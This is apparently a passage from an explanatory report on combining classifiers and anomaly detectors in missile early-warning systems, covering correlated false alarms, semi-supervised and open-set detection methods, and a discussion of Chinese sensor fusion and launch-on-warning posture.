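| Rule | Simulated attacks detected | Unseen attacks detected | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, assuming independence | 94% | 66% | 2.0 |
| Either, exact | 82% | 66% | 1.8 |
| Both, assuming independence | 54% | Under 0.1% | 0.001 |
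| Both, exact | 66% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The classifier catches nearly every simulated attack that the anomaly detector catches, so the "either" rule detects almost no additional simulated attacks. The "both" rule raises about 200 times as many false alarms as it would if the two methods' false alarms were independent. Using the classifier alone, with its threshold raised to match the "both" rule's false-alarm rate, would work slightly better, detecting 68 per cent of the simulated attacks.

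The "either" rule is more useful for guarding against unseen attacks. To stay within one false alarm per 1,000 observations, engineers can allow each model half that rate. The pair then detects 76 per cent of the simulated attacks and 59 per cent of the unseen ones. The classifier alone detects 82 per cent of the simulated attacks but 0.1 per cent of the unseen ones.

### False alarms with a shared cause

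Let each model have a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and suppose that a share $c$ of each model's false alarms come from causes that set off both. If the rest are independent, the rate of joint false alarms is

$$P(\text{both})=c\,\alpha+(1-c)^2\alpha^2$$

If each model has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a tenth of those alarms share a cause with the other model's, both models will raise a false alarm on about 1 in 10,000 events, which is 100 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. At 8,000 infrared events a year, that would mean a joint false alarm about every 15 months instead of once in 125 years.

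Assuming independence underestimates the rate of joint false alarms by a factor of roughly $c/\alpha$, where $c$ is the fraction of false alarms that share a cause and $\alpha$ is each model's false alarm rate. The error therefore grows as false alarms become rarer. If each model had a false alarm rate of 1 in 8 million and a tenth of the alarms still shared a cause, the factor would be about 800,000.

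### A classifier in front of an anomaly detector

Engineers can also run the models one after the other. If the anomaly detector runs first, the classifier examines only the anomalies and sorts them into known attacks, known harmless causes and unexplained events. This can remove many false alarms, but an attack that looks routine never reaches the classifier. If the classifier runs first, it picks out the attacks it recognises and passes everything else to the anomaly detector. This order amounts to the "either" rule.

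In *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023), Macko, Pištek and colleagues tested a classifier-first design on traffic from an internet provider. The background traffic was real, while some attacks were real and others staged. Each observation used 69 features to summarise three minutes of traffic from one address. A random forest first screened for known attacks, and an autoencoder trained on background traffic then checked the remaining observations.

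The test data had 1,918 attack windows and about 2.6 million background windows. The first three rows below are the study's results, and the last follows from them by subtraction:

| Rule | Attack windows detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,859 | 4,948 |
| Autoencoder alone | 1,470 | 341,274 |
| Either | 1,914 | 341,827 |
| Both | 1,415 | 4,395 |

The autoencoder also flagged 4,395 of the windows on which the classifier raised a false alarm, or about 89 per cent. If the two methods' errors had been independent, it would have flagged about 650, or 13 per cent. Requiring both methods to raise an alarm would have removed only 11 per cent of the classifier's false alarms, but 24 per cent of its detections.

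Macko and colleagues then withheld some types of attack from the classifier's training data. The table gives the share of the withheld attacks that each design detected:

| Withheld attack | Classifier alone | Classifier, then autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 99.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 65% |
| Flood | 0% | 11% |
| Port scans, one attacker and one target | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans, four attackers and four targets | 91% | 91% |
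| Both kinds of port scan | 0% | 10% |

The combination was clearly better for spam and botnet traffic. The classifier alone did better when only one of the two kinds of port scan was missing from its training data, because training on the other kind let it recognise the missing one. It detected as many scans as the combination but raised false alarms on only about 0.2 per cent of background windows, compared with 13 per cent for the combination.

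The study counts the 10 and 11 per cent in the table as an advantage of the combination. But the combination also flagged 13 per cent of ordinary traffic, and flagging windows at random at that rate would have caught slightly more of these attacks. The researchers deliberately set a low threshold for the autoencoder, and missile warning could not tolerate anything close to its false-alarm rate.

Chaining models can also fail. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried nine designs in which an anomaly detector first decided whether an observation resembled the training data, and a classifier then separated normal observations from known anomalies. All nine did about as well as guessing.

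### "Unknown" as an answer

A classifier normally has to choose one of the classes it knows. In open-set recognition, it must label members of the known classes correctly and answer "unknown" for everything else. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for the radio signals of drones. The software calculates the Mahalanobis distance $d_k$ from a new signal to the centre of each known class $k$. It assigns the signal to the nearest class only if

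$$d_k<\mu_k+3\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within that class. Otherwise, the signal goes into a pool of unknowns, which the software later sorts into new classes.

This rule would have caught the earlier mistake, in which the classifier gave the nearest of three simulated scenarios a probability of 0.998 even though the track lay 6, 7 and 8 standard deviations from them. With two features, members of a class lie an average of 1.25 standard deviations from its centre, and these distances have a standard deviation of 0.66, so the limit is about 3.2. The track is outside this limit for all three scenarios, so the software would label the track "unknown".

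The rule assumes that distances within a class follow a bell curve, which would put 0.13 per cent of true members outside the limit. With two Gaussian features, the real share is 0.56 per cent. In a year with 8,000 infrared events, all of them ordinary, the rule would label about 45 as unknown.

Deliberate interference is a further difficulty. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested a network on radar data contaminated by jamming. The network used OpenMax, which estimates the probability that a target is unknown from its distance to known classes, and it separated known from unknown targets better than competing designs did.

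Drone software can set an unknown signal aside, but a warning officer would have to judge it within minutes. The officer would at least know that the event matched neither peacetime activity nor any simulated attack, and could turn to another sensor instead of checking predictions based on the wrong scenario. Both methods would still miss an attack disguised as a satellite launch, because in its first minutes it would fall well within a known harmless class.

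### One model for both kinds of data

Engineers can also combine the two methods during training. Wheat and colleagues tested one way to do this, XGBOD, which gives a classifier the scores of several anomaly detectors as extra features. In missile warning, the classifier would learn from simulated attacks how much weight to give each score, so it could learn to ignore a useful score if the simulation was poor.

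Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that a combined model should start from a description of normal data. They trained several methods on artificial data with two normal clusters and one small cluster of anomalies, then added two new anomaly clusters to the test data. Methods derived from classifiers missed the new clusters. A detector that used no labels had a detection rate of about 40 per cent. The researchers' own method did better than all of these.

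Their method extends SVDD, which encloses normal data in a sphere. If the only labels are for anomalies, the training problem is

$$\min_{R,\gamma,c}\;R^2-\kappa\gamma+\eta_u\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\bigr)+\eta_l\sum_j\max\bigl(0,R^2+\gamma-\|\phi(\tilde x_j)-c\|^2\bigr)$$

The first sum penalises ordinary examples $x_i$ outside the sphere. The second penalises labelled anomalies $\tilde x_j$ that are inside it or too close to its surface, and $\gamma$ sets how far outside they should be. The weights $\kappa$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_l$ balance these aims. The sphere still has to fit tightly around normal data, so a new kind of anomaly can fall outside it too.

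Deep SAD, the method from the clothing experiment, does something similar with a neural network. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, train it to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\eta\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\|\phi(\tilde x_j)-c\|^2}\right]$$

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. With $\eta=1$, a labelled anomaly at a distance of 0.1 from the centre adds 100 to the bracket, and one at a distance of 10 adds only 0.01. The network therefore moves anomalies away from the centre without having to gather them in one place. When the researchers instead rewarded distance without limit, training broke down.

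"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" tested Deep SAD on three image collections, starting with one normal class, one class of labelled anomalies and eight classes of new anomalies. Deep SAD outperformed the other methods on CIFAR-10, the hardest collection. An ordinary classifier did poorly on new anomalies when it had few labels. With more classes of labelled anomalies, the classifier caught up with Deep SAD on the two easier collections but not on CIFAR-10. For missile warning, this suggests that varied attack scenarios are more useful than many versions of one scenario.

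Ruff and colleagues recommend using labelled examples whenever some are available, but a test on real radar data gave mixed results. In *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2021) used a coastal radar's recordings of cargo ships, fishing ships, passenger ships and tankers. They treated one type as normal and gave Deep SAD some labelled examples of another. Labels raised the average AUC when cargo or passenger ships were the normal class, and 1 per cent of labelled anomalies helped about as much as 10 per cent. When tankers were the normal class, labels lowered the average, entirely because of the runs with labelled cargo ships.

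The drop might have occurred because the ships were similar in size, just as the labelled shirts that Ye and colleagues used resembled the tops in their normal data. But the drop did not occur when the researchers swapped the roles of cargo ships and tankers, so similar size can't be the whole explanation. Engineers could easily fail to predict which simulated attacks would cause such a drop.

Deep SAD's score is also hard to interpret, because it is a distance in a neural network's output space. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) derives p-values for observations that Deep SVDD or Deep SAD has flagged. The p-values account for the methods selecting those observations because of their high scores. The derivation assumes a Gaussian model of the data.

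### Training against unrelated or random data

Engineers can use examples that nobody believes to be realistic attacks. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, the model also trains on a large collection of data unlike its normal data. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the training penalty has the form

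$$\text{usual penalty on known data}+\lambda\times\text{penalty on outliers}$$

The second penalty is lowest when a classifier with three known classes gives each class a probability of one third on an outlier. Outlier exposure helped detect kinds of anomalies that were absent from training. The researchers also used it to reduce the error in which image models rate house numbers as more normal than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

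The choice of outliers matters less if the model also keeps a tight boundary around normal data. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example, in which an ordinary classifier generalised well only when the training outliers were representative of the test anomalies, while a method with a compact normal region did so even when they were not. But outlier exposure has trouble with very diverse normal data and with subtle anomalies. Missile warning has both, since peacetime data are varied and an attack can look like a missile test.

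Lau and colleagues combine known anomalies with synthetic ones scattered evenly over the range of the features. If a share $s$ of the anomalies in training are known ones with density $h_-$, and the features run from 0 to 1, the classifier learns an anomaly density of

$$h_2(x)=s\,h_-(x)+(1-s)$$

The constant $1-s$ prevents the classifier from treating an observation as normal just because it resembles the known anomalies even less than it resembles normal data. In the earlier one-feature example, with non-attack data centred on 0 and simulated attacks on 2, the classifier put the odds against an attack at more than a billion to one for an observation at −10. If engineers replace half of the simulated attacks with examples scattered evenly from −50 to 50, and the two classes are equal in size, the classifier counts everything below about −3 as an anomaly. This adds about 1.5 false alarms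 per 1,000 observations.

In tests on tables, images and text, adding synthetic anomalies to an ordinary neural classifier improved its results on 19 of 24 unknown types of anomaly. Deep SAD improved on only 9 of the 24. On one collection of network attacks, the classifier's area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher for better detectors, rose from 0.35 to 0.79 for floods. Guessing would have scored 0.43, so the original classifier did worse than guessing. When synthetic examples greatly outnumber real ones, the classifier gets worse at detecting known anomalies. With 20 times as many synthetic as real examples, the score for the known attack type fell from 0.61 to 0.30.

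Lau and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible error as the numbers of normal, known and synthetic examples all grow. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. For one plausible choice of the smoothness constants, and ignoring logarithms, halving the bound on the excess error takes about six times as much data with two features, and about $3\times10^{15}$ times as much with 100. More importantly, the lowest possible error in the theorem applies to the mixture of anomalies the engineers chose, which may be very different from a real attack.

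### Two models and one satellite

Independent confirmation requires agreement between sensors that use different physics, so two models that analyze the same satellite's data can't provide it. If sunlight on clouds produces a false track, both models receive it. Training them on different data doesn't fix this, because the error is already in their input.

Agreement between the models is still useful as a check on the software. If someone has set one model's threshold wrongly, a disagreement between the two may expose the mistake. But an officer who sees two alarms could easily count them as two pieces of evidence. If each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100, the combined ratio is 10,000 if the models are independent, but only 100 if the second always repeats the first.

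A single model that combines satellite and radar data can also raise an alarm without independent confirmation. Suppose the satellite data have a likelihood ratio of one million for an attack, while the radar detects nothing and has a ratio of 0.01, which is evidence against one. A model that multiplies the ratios gets 10,000 and reports an attack with high confidence. A rule that required a ratio above 100 from each sensor would raise no alarm. Multiplying is better if both ratios are right, but a satellite fault missing from the training data could make the satellite ratio far too high.

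### Sensor fusion in China

This concern is central to an analysis published in April 2026 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. China has satellites and radars for detecting incoming missiles. According to *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025), China has all the elements of a rudimentary ability to launch on warning, or retaliate before the enemy's warheads land.

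Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably doesn't require independent confirmation before retaliating. They cite published Chinese research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one result. One study, by people associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aimed to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic. Other authors with military affiliations used AI-assisted models to merge measurements from several sensors. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

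Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise and keep a system working after one sensor fails. But they worry that a fused result makes it harder to trace an alarm back to individual sensors, and that operators short of time may rely on it instead of checking whether the sensors agree.

The research papers are documented, but Richter and Tom, students at the University of California, Berkeley, infer that the safeguard of independent confirmation is absent. They base this on the published interest in fusion and AI, the Chinese military's emphasis on speed, and the scarcity of proposals for political or regulatory safeguards. They call the absence likely in their summary but concede in their conclusion that secrecy makes it difficult to judge with high confidence. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper,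 Cheng (2025) considers it uncertain how much verification China will require.

A Chinese expert wrote in the military's newspaper in 2021 that the false warnings of 1980 and 1983 were reasons not to automate retaliation. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have also studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites.

Richter and Tom list evidence that would change their assessment, such as separate algorithms for each type of sensor or proof that the people who make the decision use fused results only as advice. They found little of either in Chinese publications, but a military that had such safeguards might well keep them secret.
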